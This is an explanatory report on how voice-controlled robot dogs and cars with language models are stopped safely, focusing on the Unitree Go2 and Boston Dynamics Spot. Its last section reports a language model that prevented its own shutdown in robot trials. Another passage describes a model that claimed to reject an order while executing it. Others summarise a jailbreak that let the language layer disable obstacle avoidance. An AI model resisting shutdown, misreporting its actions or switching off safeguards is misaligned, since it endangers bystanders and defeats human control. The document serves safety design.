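# How commercial voice-controlled robots and cars with language models are kept safe and stopped

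## How a spoken order reaches the motors, and what counts as a stop

Companies now sell robot dogs, humanoid robots and cars with voice assistants that run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these assistants only talk, but others can make the machine move. *ChatGPT's Best Friend* reports that the Go2 Pro, a robot dog of about 15 kilograms that the Chinese company Unitree launched at $2,800, follows spoken orders in plain language. Keeping such a machine safe requires blocking bad orders before they reach the motors and being able to stop the machine once it is moving. Stopping it is much less certain when the order to stop has to pass through the same microphone, network and language model as the order to move.

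### From microphone to motor

Products differ in detail, but the designs that several research groups have published handle an order such as "walk forward one metre" in roughly the same steps. Some of these designs run on robots that consumers can buy. Speech recognition and the language model together form the language layer, which turns what a person says into a reply or an order to the machine.

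| Step | What happens to the order | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A small detector picks up the wake phrase and opens the audio to the rest of the system | On the machine |
| End of speech | Software judges that the speaker has finished | Either |
| Speech recognition | Audio becomes text | Often in the cloud |
| Language model | Text becomes a call such as "walk forward, 1 m, 30% speed" | Usually in the cloud |
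| Software check | The call passes, fails or leads to a question | On the machine, where one exists |
| Motion function | A ready-made walking movement starts with those settings | On the machine |
| Locomotion controller | Software computes commands for each joint | On the machine |
| Motors | The legs move | On the machine |

The wake word serves privacy as much as convenience. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a voice interface for a robot arm on a wheelchair. Audio leaves the laptop only after someone says the wake phrase, so a caregiver's conversation nearby does not reach the cloud model.

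Next the software has to judge when the speaker has finished, a step called endpointing. If it stops listening too early, the robot gets "walk forward" without the "one metre", and if it waits too long, every order arrives late, including an order to stop. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, lists endpointing among the ways to make a robot more responsive, along with processing the audio as it comes in. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a simpler solution for a robot arm, in which the speaker ends each order with the word "execute".

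Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QuadFM*, recognised speech in the cloud and sent the resulting instruction to a Unitree Go2 X robot dog, which did the rest on board. Xiao and Cossovich send raw audio directly to a cloud model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because a separate transcription step makes mistakes on short commands. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, mostly tested cloud models, but they also ran a Unitree G1 humanoid with local speech recognition and a local language model in a first demonstration.

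The language model returns a short structured record with the name of a motion function (a ready-made movement such as "walk forward" or "sit") and its settings. Bajrami and colleagues gave their models functions for walking forward and backward, turning and stopping, each with a speed in percent. In *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (Muhtadin, Putu A. B. M. and colleagues, 2025), users typed instructions in Indonesian, and a cloud-hosted Gemini model returned a list of "goto" commands naming places in the building, such as the pantry. One computer on the robot dog then planned the route and another drove the legs.

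The locomotion controller is the software on the robot that keeps it balanced and drives the joint motors many times a second. On Gao and colleagues' robot dog, a motion generator produced movements at 2 Hz (twice a second) and the controller tracked them at 50 Hz, both on board. Because balance cannot wait for a network, a robot dog that loses its cloud connection in mid-stride should not fall over. But it may well keep walking, because the order it is carrying out is already on board. An order to walk forward one metre ends by itself, but an order to follow someone has no set end, and in the tests in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) it ran in an endless loop.

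The first half of this chain looks much the same in a car, where the spoken order controls functions such as lights, windows and route guidance.

### Refusals, checks and independent stops

Designers can put safeguards in the language model, between the model and the motors, or on a separate path that bypasses the model.

A language model can refuse an order. The maker of a cloud model may train it to decline harmful requests, which is a remote check because the model runs on a company's servers, and a robot's developers may add safety rules to the model's instructions. Bajrami and colleagues tested how well models follow such written rules. They gave four models five rules, including a speed cap of 30% when a person was closer than one metre and a full halt when a person was closer than half a metre, and then ran sessions of 100 scripted commands with simulated sensor readings. Over five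 sessions with the full conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times, and qwen3:8b, a small model that ran locally, 156 times. In one logged turn, with a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the order but called the walking function at 50% speed.

All four models are small and well behind the best of late 2026, so these counts are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Better rule-following does not remove the problem entirely, though, because a model can follow its instructions and still steer a robot badly. In *A Paragraph is All It Takes*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) connected a remote Llama model to a Unitree Go2 Air robot, instructed the model to behave like a dog, and gave it readings from a laser scanner so that the robot would avoid obstacles. The robot turned towards the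 obstacles instead. When the researchers asked why, the reply was that it was trying to smell the dangerous object. They fixed this by rewording the readings, for instance by adding that a frightened human stood 32 centimetres to the left, so collision avoidance still depended on the model.

Software between the model and the motors is more predictable, since it only has to compare a request with fixed limits. Its simplest form is a closed list of functions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGo*, let the model on a Unitree Go2 choose skills from a library and set their parameters within fixed ranges, and nothing else. A new skill has to pass code review and a test in simulation before it enters the library. Xiao and Cossovich go further and run five checks on every request before their arm moves:

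1. The function and its fields match the list.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained routine exists and the user may run it.
4. The controller is ready, the camera can see the target, and nobody has interrupted.
5. Step size, speed and reach stay within limits.

Speed limits and obstacle avoidance belong in this layer too. Such a test is an on-device check if it runs on the machine and works without a network. Muhtadin and colleagues also have a list of valid actions and a rule against invented destinations, but they wrote both into the model's prompt, so in practice these are closer to refusals than to checks.

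A check can only block what its designers foresaw. "Walk forward one metre" is a valid call with a valid distance, but it is unsafe if a toddler has just sat down in front of the robot and the obstacle sensor misses the child. Somebody then has to stop the robot, preferably in a way that does not involve the language model.

Xiao and Cossovich keep a second detector running on the laptop at all times. It responds only to "stop" and "pause", and it signals the arm's controller directly. It halted the arm in all 20 trials, with a median of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement. This is still a spoken stop, so it needs a working microphone, a running laptop and a room quiet enough for the detector, but it doesn't need the network or the language model. The result is encouraging, but the test speakers were lab members, so it is weak evidence that the detector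 would work for a frightened person shouting across a noisy room.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracked rescue robot that is stopped without speech. An electronic switch cuts all power to the motors. Wired buttons on the robot's arm operate the switch even if the microcontroller on the stop board has failed, and a handheld transmitter operates it by radio. The transmitter also sends a keepalive signal at set intervals, and the robot cuts its own motor power if 300 milliseconds pass without one. Losing the connection therefore stops the robot, whereas a spoken stop that depends on the cloud fails when the connection is lost.

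### What counts as an emergency stop

Machinery engineers use "emergency stop" in the strict sense defined by ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It is a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. ISO requires it to be available at all times, to override everything else the machine is doing, and to hold until a person deliberately resets it. The reset itself must not start the machine. The stop must create no additional hazard, and nobody should have to think through its effects before using it. ISO treats it as a complement to guards and other safety functions, not a substitute for them.

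A spoken stop doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, even when it works well, because ISO defines the device that triggers one as manually actuated. The bigger problem is that loud music, a muted microphone or, for a cloud assistant, a dropped connection can disable the stop without warning the person relying on it. Resetting by voice is awkward too. On the robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, the speech module intercepts the word "STOP" before the text reaches the planner, and the arm stays stopped until the user says "OKAY". Both words worked in every trial, but people say "okay" constantly, often just after something alarming has stopped, so they could release the arm by accident.

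A standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, lists them:

- Category 0: remove the power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to a controlled halt, then remove the power.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency, but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves power at the motors, so a software fault can start the machine again.

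### Why legged robots sink instead of switching off

A category 0 stop suits a factory arm because the arm has a fixed base and brakes typically hold its joints once the power is cut. A legged robot, however, needs working motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Cutting the power is therefore hard to reconcile with ISO's rule against additional hazards. ISO's *Robotics*, a standard for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", is still a committee draft.

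Damping mode is a common compromise. Each joint motor gives up its target position and only resists motion, with a torque roughly proportional to the speed at which the joint is turning:

$$\tau = -b\,\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the joint's speed and $b$ is a constant that sets how strong the resistance is. A joint at rest gets no torque, so the legs cannot hold the body up. As gravity begins to fold the knees, the resistance grows, and the robot sinks instead of dropping. A robot dog with its four feet spread will mostly go straight down, but a humanoid may still topple because it has a higher centre of mass over a smaller base.

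Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* covers both approaches on one machine, the RBQ robot dog. The push button on the robot's rear puts every joint into damping, and the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all motors. Rainbow Robotics warns that the legs do not lock after a power cut, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs or a slope. The company advises users to assume a stopping distance of up to about one metre, even on flat ground.

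Other makers also give damping a special status. Unitree's *Go1 Edu*, the documentation for an earlier Unitree dog, lists it as a "soft emergency stop" that works from any mode. The dog also has a slower sequence, in which it stops walking, lowers its body and only then goes into damping. According to AgiBot's *Motion Mode Switching*, the X2 humanoid blocks changes of motion mode after it detects a fall, but developers can always select damping or zero torque. AgiBot treats that choice as an override, in which a person takes control from the machine.

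Damping doesn't fit neatly into the stop categories. The motors keep their power, as in category 2, but the robot no longer holds a position. If the power goes off once the body is on the floor, the whole sequence looks more like category 1. The category probably matters less than which parts must work for the stop to succeed. A power cut needs a switch, while damping normally needs a charged battery and working motor electronics. Lowering the body first also needs the locomotion controller, which may be the part that has failed.

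### How far the robot travels before it stops

The distance a machine covers between the first sign of danger and standstill is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the total delay before braking begins, and $a$ the deceleration.

Measurements of $t$ for voice control through the cloud vary by a factor of ten. Gao and colleagues report about 0.5 seconds from speech to motion, with only the speech recognition in the cloud. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) reports average response times of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for OpenAI's service, using older models. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, the model took 2.4 seconds to process one motion command. Bajrami and colleagues measured medians between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds per command for their cloud models,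 compared with 1.26 seconds for the fastest local setup. Their commands were typed, so speech recognition would add to these times, but the models also had to query several sensors before acting, which a plain "stop" might not require.

These are all research systems, and none of the figures is for a spoken stop on a commercial robot. The comparison below is therefore illustrative. It assumes:

- 0.25 seconds for a person to react to something they see, a figure from *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots*;
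- 0.4 seconds to say "stop" (a guess);
- 0.05 seconds for a button already in the hand, including the radio link;
- a deceleration of 3 m/s², which seems reasonable for a controlled halt on a floor with good grip.

The allowance for the button is much longer than the 8 milliseconds that Fabian and colleagues typically measured from transmitter to motor power. Their worst case was 268 milliseconds, with only the slowest of three radio links switched on. For the slow cloud case, the table uses 3.7 seconds, the lowest of Bajrami and colleagues' cloud medians. The total delay is then 0.25 + 0.4 + 3.7 = 4.35 seconds, so a machine moving at 1 m/s travels 4.35 metres before it starts braking and another 0.17 metres while braking.

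| Way of stopping | Total delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 3.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the hand | 0.30 s | 0.5 m | 3.1 m |
| "Stop", detected on the machine | 0.86 s | 1.0 m | 5.1 m |
| "Stop", through a fast cloud service | 1.15 s | 1.3 m | 6.1 m |
| "Stop", through a slower cloud model | 4.35 s | 4.5 m | 17.3 m |

A speed of 1 m/s is a slow walk, and 3.5 m/s is about what *ChatGPT's Best Friend* gives for the Go2 Pro. At 1 m/s, the robot would finish "walk forward one metre" more than three seconds before the slower cloud stop took effect, so the one-metre limit in the order, rather than the stop, protects people.

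At 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h), the braking distance alone is 2.0 metres, twelve times what it is at 1 m/s, and even a person with a thumb on the button cannot prevent a collision with something three metres ahead. At this speed, a software speed limit would improve safety more than a faster button. The button's row also applies only if someone is holding the button. A button on the robot's back is of little use while the robot is running away. The assumed deceleration is valid only for a controlled stop. A robot dog that goes into damping at full speed will collapse and slide a distance that depends on the floor.

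Median response times also understate how long cloud models can take. In Bajrami and colleagues' tests, the slowest 5% of GPT-4o-mini's responses took 13 seconds or more, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel at least 13 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* sets out an industrial formula for the minimum distance between a person and a robot. The formula adds the distance both travel during the system's reaction time, the robot's stopping distance and margins for sensor error. Safety standards require worst-case processing times in this calculation, but an assistant that depends on the public internet has no worst-case time. Fabian and colleagues' keepalive signal does provide one, because the motors lose power at most 300 milliseconds after the robot loses contact. At 3.5 m/s, the robot would travel about one metre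 in that time.

### Five questions to ask of any such machine

The same five questions apply to a robot dog, a humanoid and a car.

1. Where does the machine interpret speech: on board, on a company's servers, or partly on each?
2. Which functions can the language model call? An assistant that can make a robot wave is a much smaller risk than one that can make it run.
3. Which protections can the language model switch off? Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces*, for programmers of the company's robot dog, offers an obstacle avoidance switch and a "resume from emergency stop" function alongside the ordinary movements. A developer who passed that whole list to a language model would let a misheard sentence disable either protection. One remedy is a state-dependent permission, a rule that blocks a function according to what the machine is doing, such as whether a car is moving.
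4. Which ways of stopping exist, and what must be working for each of them to succeed?
5. What happens when the connection drops? The machine might halt at once, finish its current order and then wait, or carry on until someone catches it.

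## How the Unitree Go2 robot dog turns speech into movement

Unitree began selling the Go2, a robot dog about 40 centimetres tall, in July 2023. Yicai Global (2026) still called it the company's current flagship in February 2026, when Unitree launched a more powerful robot dog, the As2. The Go2 comes in three versions. The Air, the cheapest at $1,600, has no voice control, but the Pro does. The Edu, a version for developers, appears to have it too, since the *Unitree Go2 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, mainly covers the Edu and includes instructions for voice commands.

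Owners can talk to the robot through a voice module inside its body, which recognises set phrases, or through BenBen, an assistant in Unitree's phone app that passes freely worded speech to a language model. The two methods depend on different things working, which matters for safety.

### Set phrases on the robot, free speech through the cloud

The module matches what it hears against a list. In Unitree's 2023 manual for the Air and Pro, the wake phrase is "Hey Benben", and each phrase after it triggers one ready-made action. These are the phrases that matter most for safety:

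| Phrase | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "Move forward" or "go ahead" | Unlocks and walks forward for 2 seconds |
| "Start running" | Starts running, with no time limit given |
| "Lie down" | Lies down |
| "Lock" | Stops moving and holds its stance |
| "Unlock" | Releases the lock |

This process doesn't use a language model. Unitree mentions "offline voice interaction" on its product page, so the module probably works without a network. It presumably can't act on "walk over to the door", because that sentence isn't on the list.

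*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how BenBen, the Go2's voice-control system, worked at the time. Software turned the owner's speech into text and sent it, with standing instructions from Unitree, to a GPT model in the cloud. The model replied with a few lines of code that called motion functions from a fixed list of 24, and the robot ran the code. The researchers were reasonably certain that the model was GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, though Unitree had not published this.

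The model can chain the 24 functions together. There are 24³ = 13,824 possible three-step sequences, even before counting the different distances and angles for each step. Unitree could test every function on its own and still never have tested the sequence that a particular sentence produces.

MYBOTSHOP writes that BenBen needs an internet connection over Wi-Fi, and that language model and login data go to Unitree whenever the robot is online. Owners can choose between automatic listening and a button in the app that they hold while speaking. The button should prevent most accidental commands, but it also makes a spoken stop nearly useless, because someone would have to find the phone and hold the button before speaking.

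It is unclear which model BenBen uses now. Unitree's app page in November 2025 referred only to a "GPT large model", and a month later Travel China's *Come and Check Out This Ultra-Cool Tech Dog* (2025) repeated that wording from Unitree's own shop. Sellers use "GPT" loosely, so the label doesn't show who made the model. In August 2026 Unitree still listed a "Benben Dog" tutorial for the app, without naming a model. Unitree also updates the robot over the internet, so it could have changed both the model and the functions since 2024. The list of 24 functions is the best public description of what BenBen can call, but it is two years old.

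### Balance and obstacle avoidance

The locomotion controller keeps the Go2 balanced whatever commands BenBen sends, since a language model would be far too slow to drive the legs itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, whereas the models tested made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A strange reply from the cloud is therefore unlikely to make the robot fall over, unless it triggers a stunt such as a roll. Staying balanced mostly protects the robot, which can still walk into someone.

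Obstacle avoidance is the on-device check that protects people. A laser scanner in the Go2's head covers a full hemisphere and detects objects as close as 5 centimetres. According to Unitree's 2023 manual, however, the robot avoids obstacles only when it moves forward. If it walks backwards or sideways, the scanner may well detect a child in its path, but nothing in the manual suggests the robot would stop.

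Avoidance is on when the robot starts. Someone can turn it off in several ways, some much easier to do by accident than others. The table includes two remote controls. The full-size handheld controller looks like a game controller. The small companion remote comes with the Pro, and an owner wears it on a belt so that the robot follows them.

| Control | To turn avoidance on | To turn it off |
|---|---|---|
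| Handheld controller | Click one button | Hold another button for 3 seconds |
| Companion remote | Press a button twice | Press the same button once |
| Voice module, Chinese phrase list | Say a set phrase | Say a set phrase |

The handheld controller correctly makes a protection harder to turn off than to turn back on. The companion remote does the opposite, so one accidental press while it hangs from a belt turns off obstacle avoidance, possibly while the robot is following its owner at up to 3 m/s.

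The robot's head light normally changes from green to blue when obstacle avoidance is turned off. But in following mode, where an accidental press seems most likely, the light is purple. Unitree gives purple priority over blue, so the light can't show that avoidance is off.

Unitree also asks users to keep the robot at least 2 metres from obstacles and crowds. With the assumptions used earlier for a button in the hand (0.3 seconds of delay and braking at 3 m/s²), that margin is enough only below about 2.7 m/s:

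$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{6} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 2.7\ \text{m/s}$$

The Pro's top speed of 3.5 m/s is well above that.

### What low-level mode removes

Developers can send the Go2 orders at two levels. A high-level order, like the ones BenBen sends, might be "walk forward at this speed", and the locomotion controller turns it into leg movements. In low-level mode, the developer's program commands the joint motors directly.

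MYBOTSHOP warns that low-level mode bypasses the balancing safeguards, and that an unsupported Go2 can fall over or damage its joints. In its test procedure, the developer suspends the robot, has it lie down, and puts the motors into damping. The developer then runs a program that moves a single rear leg with a torque of 1 newton metre, about 2% of the 45 newton metres that the strongest joint can produce.

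Obstacle avoidance probably stops working in low-level mode too, since it presumably works by changing or blocking walking orders, which this mode doesn't use. MYBOTSHOP recommends the mode only to people who want to write their own walking software. There is little reason to let a language model use it, and Berman and colleagues tested direct joint control of the Go2 only in simulation.

### The buttons that stop it

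The main stop is on the handheld controller. Holding L2 and clicking B puts the robot into damping mode. All the joint motors stop driving the legs at once, and the robot sinks to the floor. MYBOTSHOP labels this combination the emergency stop, and InDro Robotics' *GO2 Motion Control* describes the same combination.

This works only if the handheld controller has a charged battery and a radio link, and the robot has power, working motor electronics and enough working software to accept the command. The command doesn't need a phone, the internet or a language model, so it is much more dependable than anything spoken to BenBen.

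The button combination still falls short of ISO's definition of an emergency stop. ISO requires a single human action, and holding one button while clicking another is hard to count as one, particularly for a visitor who has never used the controller. If getting the combination right takes an extra half second, a Go2 at full speed travels another 1.8 metres. ISO also requires a stop to hold until someone deliberately resets it, and MYBOTSHOP's list of button commands includes no reset.

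Many owners may also not have the controller, which Unitree's product page lists as an optional extra on two of the three versions.

A Pro owner without one has the companion remote. Pressing its P button twice switches the robot to the next of three states: lying down, damping and standing up. The next state depends on the current one, so a frightened person who keeps pressing could make the robot stand up again. Unitree describes this function under instructions for "adjusting the machine", not as an emergency stop. The phone app cannot serve as a backup, because it cannot control the robot while the companion remote is in use.

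The last resort is to switch the robot off with the power button on its battery, which takes a short press and then a two-second press while the robot may be moving. Unitree warns that a standing Go2 falls heavily when it loses power, that its joints can pinch hands, and that nobody should lift it while it is on.

### What the manuals promise about a spoken stop

The printed English list has no "stop". The command that stops the robot is "Lock", presumably said after the wake phrase "Hey Benben", and few people would shout that in an emergency, such as when the robot is running towards a toddler. The Chinese list is better because it also includes the everyday expressions for "stop" and "don't move". Unitree's app has more phrases, so "stop" may work in English, but an owner who has read only the manual wouldn't know.

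Unitree advertises responses within milliseconds and high recognition accuracy for the voice module in general, but it doesn't promise that a spoken stop will work within a particular time or distance, or over the noise of a running robot. The manual tells owners to learn the "emergency braking method" before using the robot, which suggests that Unitree doesn't expect them to rely on speech.

The lock is also easy to undo. "Go ahead" both unlocks the robot and starts it walking, but ISO's rule is that resetting a stop must not restart the machine. A wake phrase makes an accident less likely, but if the module is still listening after "Lock", someone who tells another person to go ahead could start the robot walking. The robot keeps its motors powered while locked, so the lock is closest to a category 2 stop, which is not acceptable for emergencies.

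### When the connection drops

Without internet access, BenBen fails, and so does any spoken stop command that goes through it. The built-in phrases probably still work. If the handheld controller loses its radio link, the damping command cannot reach the robot.

It is unclear what a moving robot does when it loses contact with the phone. Unitree's troubleshooting advice covers how to reconnect the app, but not whether the robot stops in the meantime. Unitree warns against using the robot near strong interference from Wi-Fi or sources such as mobile phone masts, but this is difficult to avoid in a city flat.

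MYBOTSHOP is more explicit about one accessory, a Steam Deck handheld games computer that the company adapts to drive the robot over Wi-Fi. The operator has to hold down a button for the robot to move, a design known as a dead man's switch. Letting go is supposed to stop the robot, but this depends on the Wi-Fi connection. MYBOTSHOP warns that if the connection is lost or slow, the robot may keep moving or may not stop immediately.

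A keepalive signal would solve this. Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot uses one and cuts motor power when a registered stop device fails to check in, according to the company's *Robot Services*. Unitree's manual doesn't describe a comparable safeguard for the Go2. The wireless links are also a security concern, because the Go2 is among the robots with the flaws described in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

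### Why the language layer should not control obstacle avoidance

In 2024, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed that people could get around BenBen's refusals and that the language layer could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance.

The second half of that finding matters more to designers. A cloud model that receives only the words "walk forward" can't detect a person lying on the floor ahead, but the robot's laser scanner often can. Obstacle avoidance therefore catches many dangerous situations that the model's refusals inevitably miss. If the language model can turn avoidance off, however, that protection is only as reliable as the model's refusals.

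A malicious owner gains little from a model that can turn off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues note that an attacker would need physical access to the robot, and somebody standing next to a Go2 with its controller could hold the button that turns avoidance off. But the model may also let people without the controller turn avoidance off by speaking, especially with automatic listening, which may respond to guests and children. The model could also turn it off by mistake, if it misinterprets a spoken order or if avoidance appears to interfere with a task.

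Newer models are probably harder than GPT-3.5 to manipulate into doing things they should refuse. But a user can politely ask to turn off obstacle avoidance without manipulating the model. The voice module's Chinese phrase list already includes such a request, with no language model involved.

The simplest remedy is to leave the function off the list. Then no spoken command can trigger it, even if the speaker is persuasive or the model misinterprets the request. The owner would have to press a button to turn obstacle avoidance off, which seems a minor inconvenience. If Unitree wants to keep the spoken option, it could limit the damage by making permission depend on the robot's state. The robot might accept the order only while standing still, walk slowly until avoidance is back on, and restore it after a minute. Robey and colleagues call for physical safety filters, which would put hard limits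 on the robot's actions and take its surroundings into account.

The researchers sent Unitree a draft before publication and later thanked its representatives for a thoughtful discussion, but they report no fix. Unitree doesn't appear to have published a reply or said whether BenBen can still switch off avoidance.

### What happens when an outside model drives

Besides using BenBen, developers can control a Go2 with their own program and any language model they like, through interfaces that accept high-level commands. *API Interfaces*, the documentation for one of them, lists damping and "StopMove" as modes alongside balanced standing. MYBOTSHOP's interface puts both in the same list as a front flip. The program therefore has to call the stop like any other function, which it can't do if it has crashed.

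Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) shows how quickly newcomers can get this far. In August 2025 the company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two equal teams. Each team had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controls, then with its own software, and finally without human steering. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic doesn't name the robot in its account, but Berman and colleagues identify it as the Go2.

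The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
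|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| The same four and one more | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |

With only two teams, much of the difference between them could come from who was on each. But the drop from hours to minutes is too large to explain that way. Writing the software that connects a language model to a Go2 is no longer very hard, so more of these robots will probably run on software that no manufacturer has tested. One member of the team with Claude built a controller as a diversion that took plain-language commands, such as walking backward or doing push-ups.

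The near-collision happened because the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, and the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the people sitting there. The event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone or broke anything.

The order was valid, the speed was a slow walk and the movement was set to end on its own, but it ended too late. Anthropic doesn't mention obstacle avoidance, so it is unclear whether the feature was off or failed to react. A table is a difficult obstacle for a robot 40 centimetres tall, because at that height it is mostly empty space between the legs.

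The way the robot stopped is more worrying than the mistake. One of the teams had received a handheld controller, and at 1 m/s a person holding it could have stopped the robot within about half a metre. But the rules of that phase required the teams to put their controllers down and use their own software, so a person had to catch the 15-kilogram robot by hand, which is roughly what Unitree tells owners not to do. This worked at walking pace but would be a bad idea at 3.5 m/s. Anyone who repeats such an experiment should give the handheld controller to someone whose only job is to watch the robot.

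That person is still needed with newer models. Berman and colleagues had several models steer a real Go2 around an office using its camera, while separate software handled the walking. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead but judged it out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged the bin a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. Under Grok 4.1 Fast, the robot charged at a glass door because its target, a table, was reflected in the glass. The researchers stopped it in time.

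Asking a person to approve each command, as Ilie and colleagues did, would catch some of these errors, but it might not have caught the five-metre walk, because the people who gave that order thought it was fine.

### A stop that the model can edit

In Palisade Research's February 2026 *Technical Report*, a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

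Palisade's summary doesn't give the make of the robot, which may or may not have been a Go2. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even one case would show the same design problem. Pressing the physical shutdown button only sent a request to software that the model could change, so the button could work only as long as the model didn't change that software.

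A stop is independent of the model only if nothing the model does can prevent it. This test is stricter than asking whether the model is likely to interfere, and it covers accidental as well as deliberate interference. A model that reorganises code to make the robot patrol more smoothly could accidentally disable the stop, and the fault might go unnoticed until someone pressed the button.

People disagree about the motive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test, run entirely on a computer, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish its task. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions gave shutdown priority. In Palisade's robot simulations, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it. Clear instructions help, but a stop that relies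 on them has the same weakness as a refusal, because both depend on how the model behaves.

Developers can make a stop more independent of the model by denying the model permission to change the relevant files, running the stop on a separate computer, or using a switch that cuts the power without software. The Go2 already has some of this separation. According to the University of Southampton's notes on its Go2, Unitree locks the robot's internal computer, and users run their programs on an added Nvidia computer or a PC. If the handheld controller's signal goes straight to the locked computer, which seems likely, a model running on one of those other computers normally cannot edit the damping command.

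A program that is still running might order the robot to stand up again after someone has put it into damping, and MYBOTSHOP doesn't say whether the robot would ignore that order. Once the robot is on the floor, the operator should end the program or press the battery's two catches and pull it out.

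## How Boston Dynamics Spot keeps its emergency stop apart from the language model

According to Boston Dynamics, the motors of its robot dog Spot cannot get power while any of the robot's emergency stops is active, whatever movement commands a program sends. The customer determines how independent the stop is by running it either on a separate device or inside the same program as the language model.

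Spot is an industrial robot that weighs 32.7 kg, more than twice as much as the Go2, and walks at up to 1.6 m/s, less than half the Go2 Pro's top speed. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) restricts it to professional use in industrial or controlled places, prohibits use in homes, and requires a risk assessment before use. Unlike Unitree, Boston Dynamics can therefore assume, at least in theory, that the operator is trained.

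### How the stop service works

Spot's software stop relies on keepalive signals from one or more stop endpoints. An endpoint is a program or device that must keep confirming that the robot may run. It could be the tablet that an operator drives the robot with, a laptop showing a stop button, or the program that commands movement. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* sets out the steps:

1. A program sends the robot a configuration, which lists the endpoints and how long each may go without checking in (its timeout).
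2. Each endpoint registers with the robot.
3. Each endpoint checks in repeatedly and reports one of three levels: "none", "settle then cut" or "cut".
4. The robot allows motor power only while every endpoint has reported "none" and checked in within its timeout.

Each check-in must include a response to a number that the robot sent in its previous reply. The response is the same number with each binary digit flipped, so 1010 becomes 0101. A correct response shows that messages are getting through in both directions, but it doesn't prove who sent it, because any program could calculate it. A wrong response doesn't reset the timer.

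By default, the Python software from Boston Dynamics (2023) checks in three times per timeout period, or once a second with a 3-second timeout.

Boston Dynamics (2022) defines a two-stage response to a missed deadline in the service's protocol file. When the timeout passes, the robot tries to stop walking and sit down before it cuts motor power. When a second deadline passes, it cuts the power whatever it is doing. The second deadline typically falls 3 to 4 seconds after the first, unless the developer sets it.

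| | Settle, then cut | Immediate cut |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Stops, sits, then loses motor power | Loses motor power at once |
| What must work | Locomotion controller, motors and somewhere to sit | Little beyond the circuit that cuts the power |
| Main danger | The robot keeps moving a little longer | The robot drops where it is |
| Closest stop category | 1 | 0 |

Spot's first software release had only the immediate power cut, so a lost connection made the robot fall. Boston Dynamics added the gentler sequence in release 1.1. The second deadline is still necessary because a robot with a faulty locomotion controller might never sit.

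An operator can also trigger a stop without waiting for a timeout. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* provides a small stand-alone program with a red button that cuts power to all the motors and a green one that releases the stop. As ISO requires, releasing the stop allows the motors to be powered but doesn't turn them on.

Spot also has a button at the rear of its body that cuts power to the motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. This is the closest Spot comes to an emergency stop in ISO's sense, because it needs only one press and no wireless link, unlike the two-button combination on the Go2's controller. But somebody has to reach the robot to press it, so the operator's tablet is usually the better choice while Spot is moving.

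### A separate permission to move

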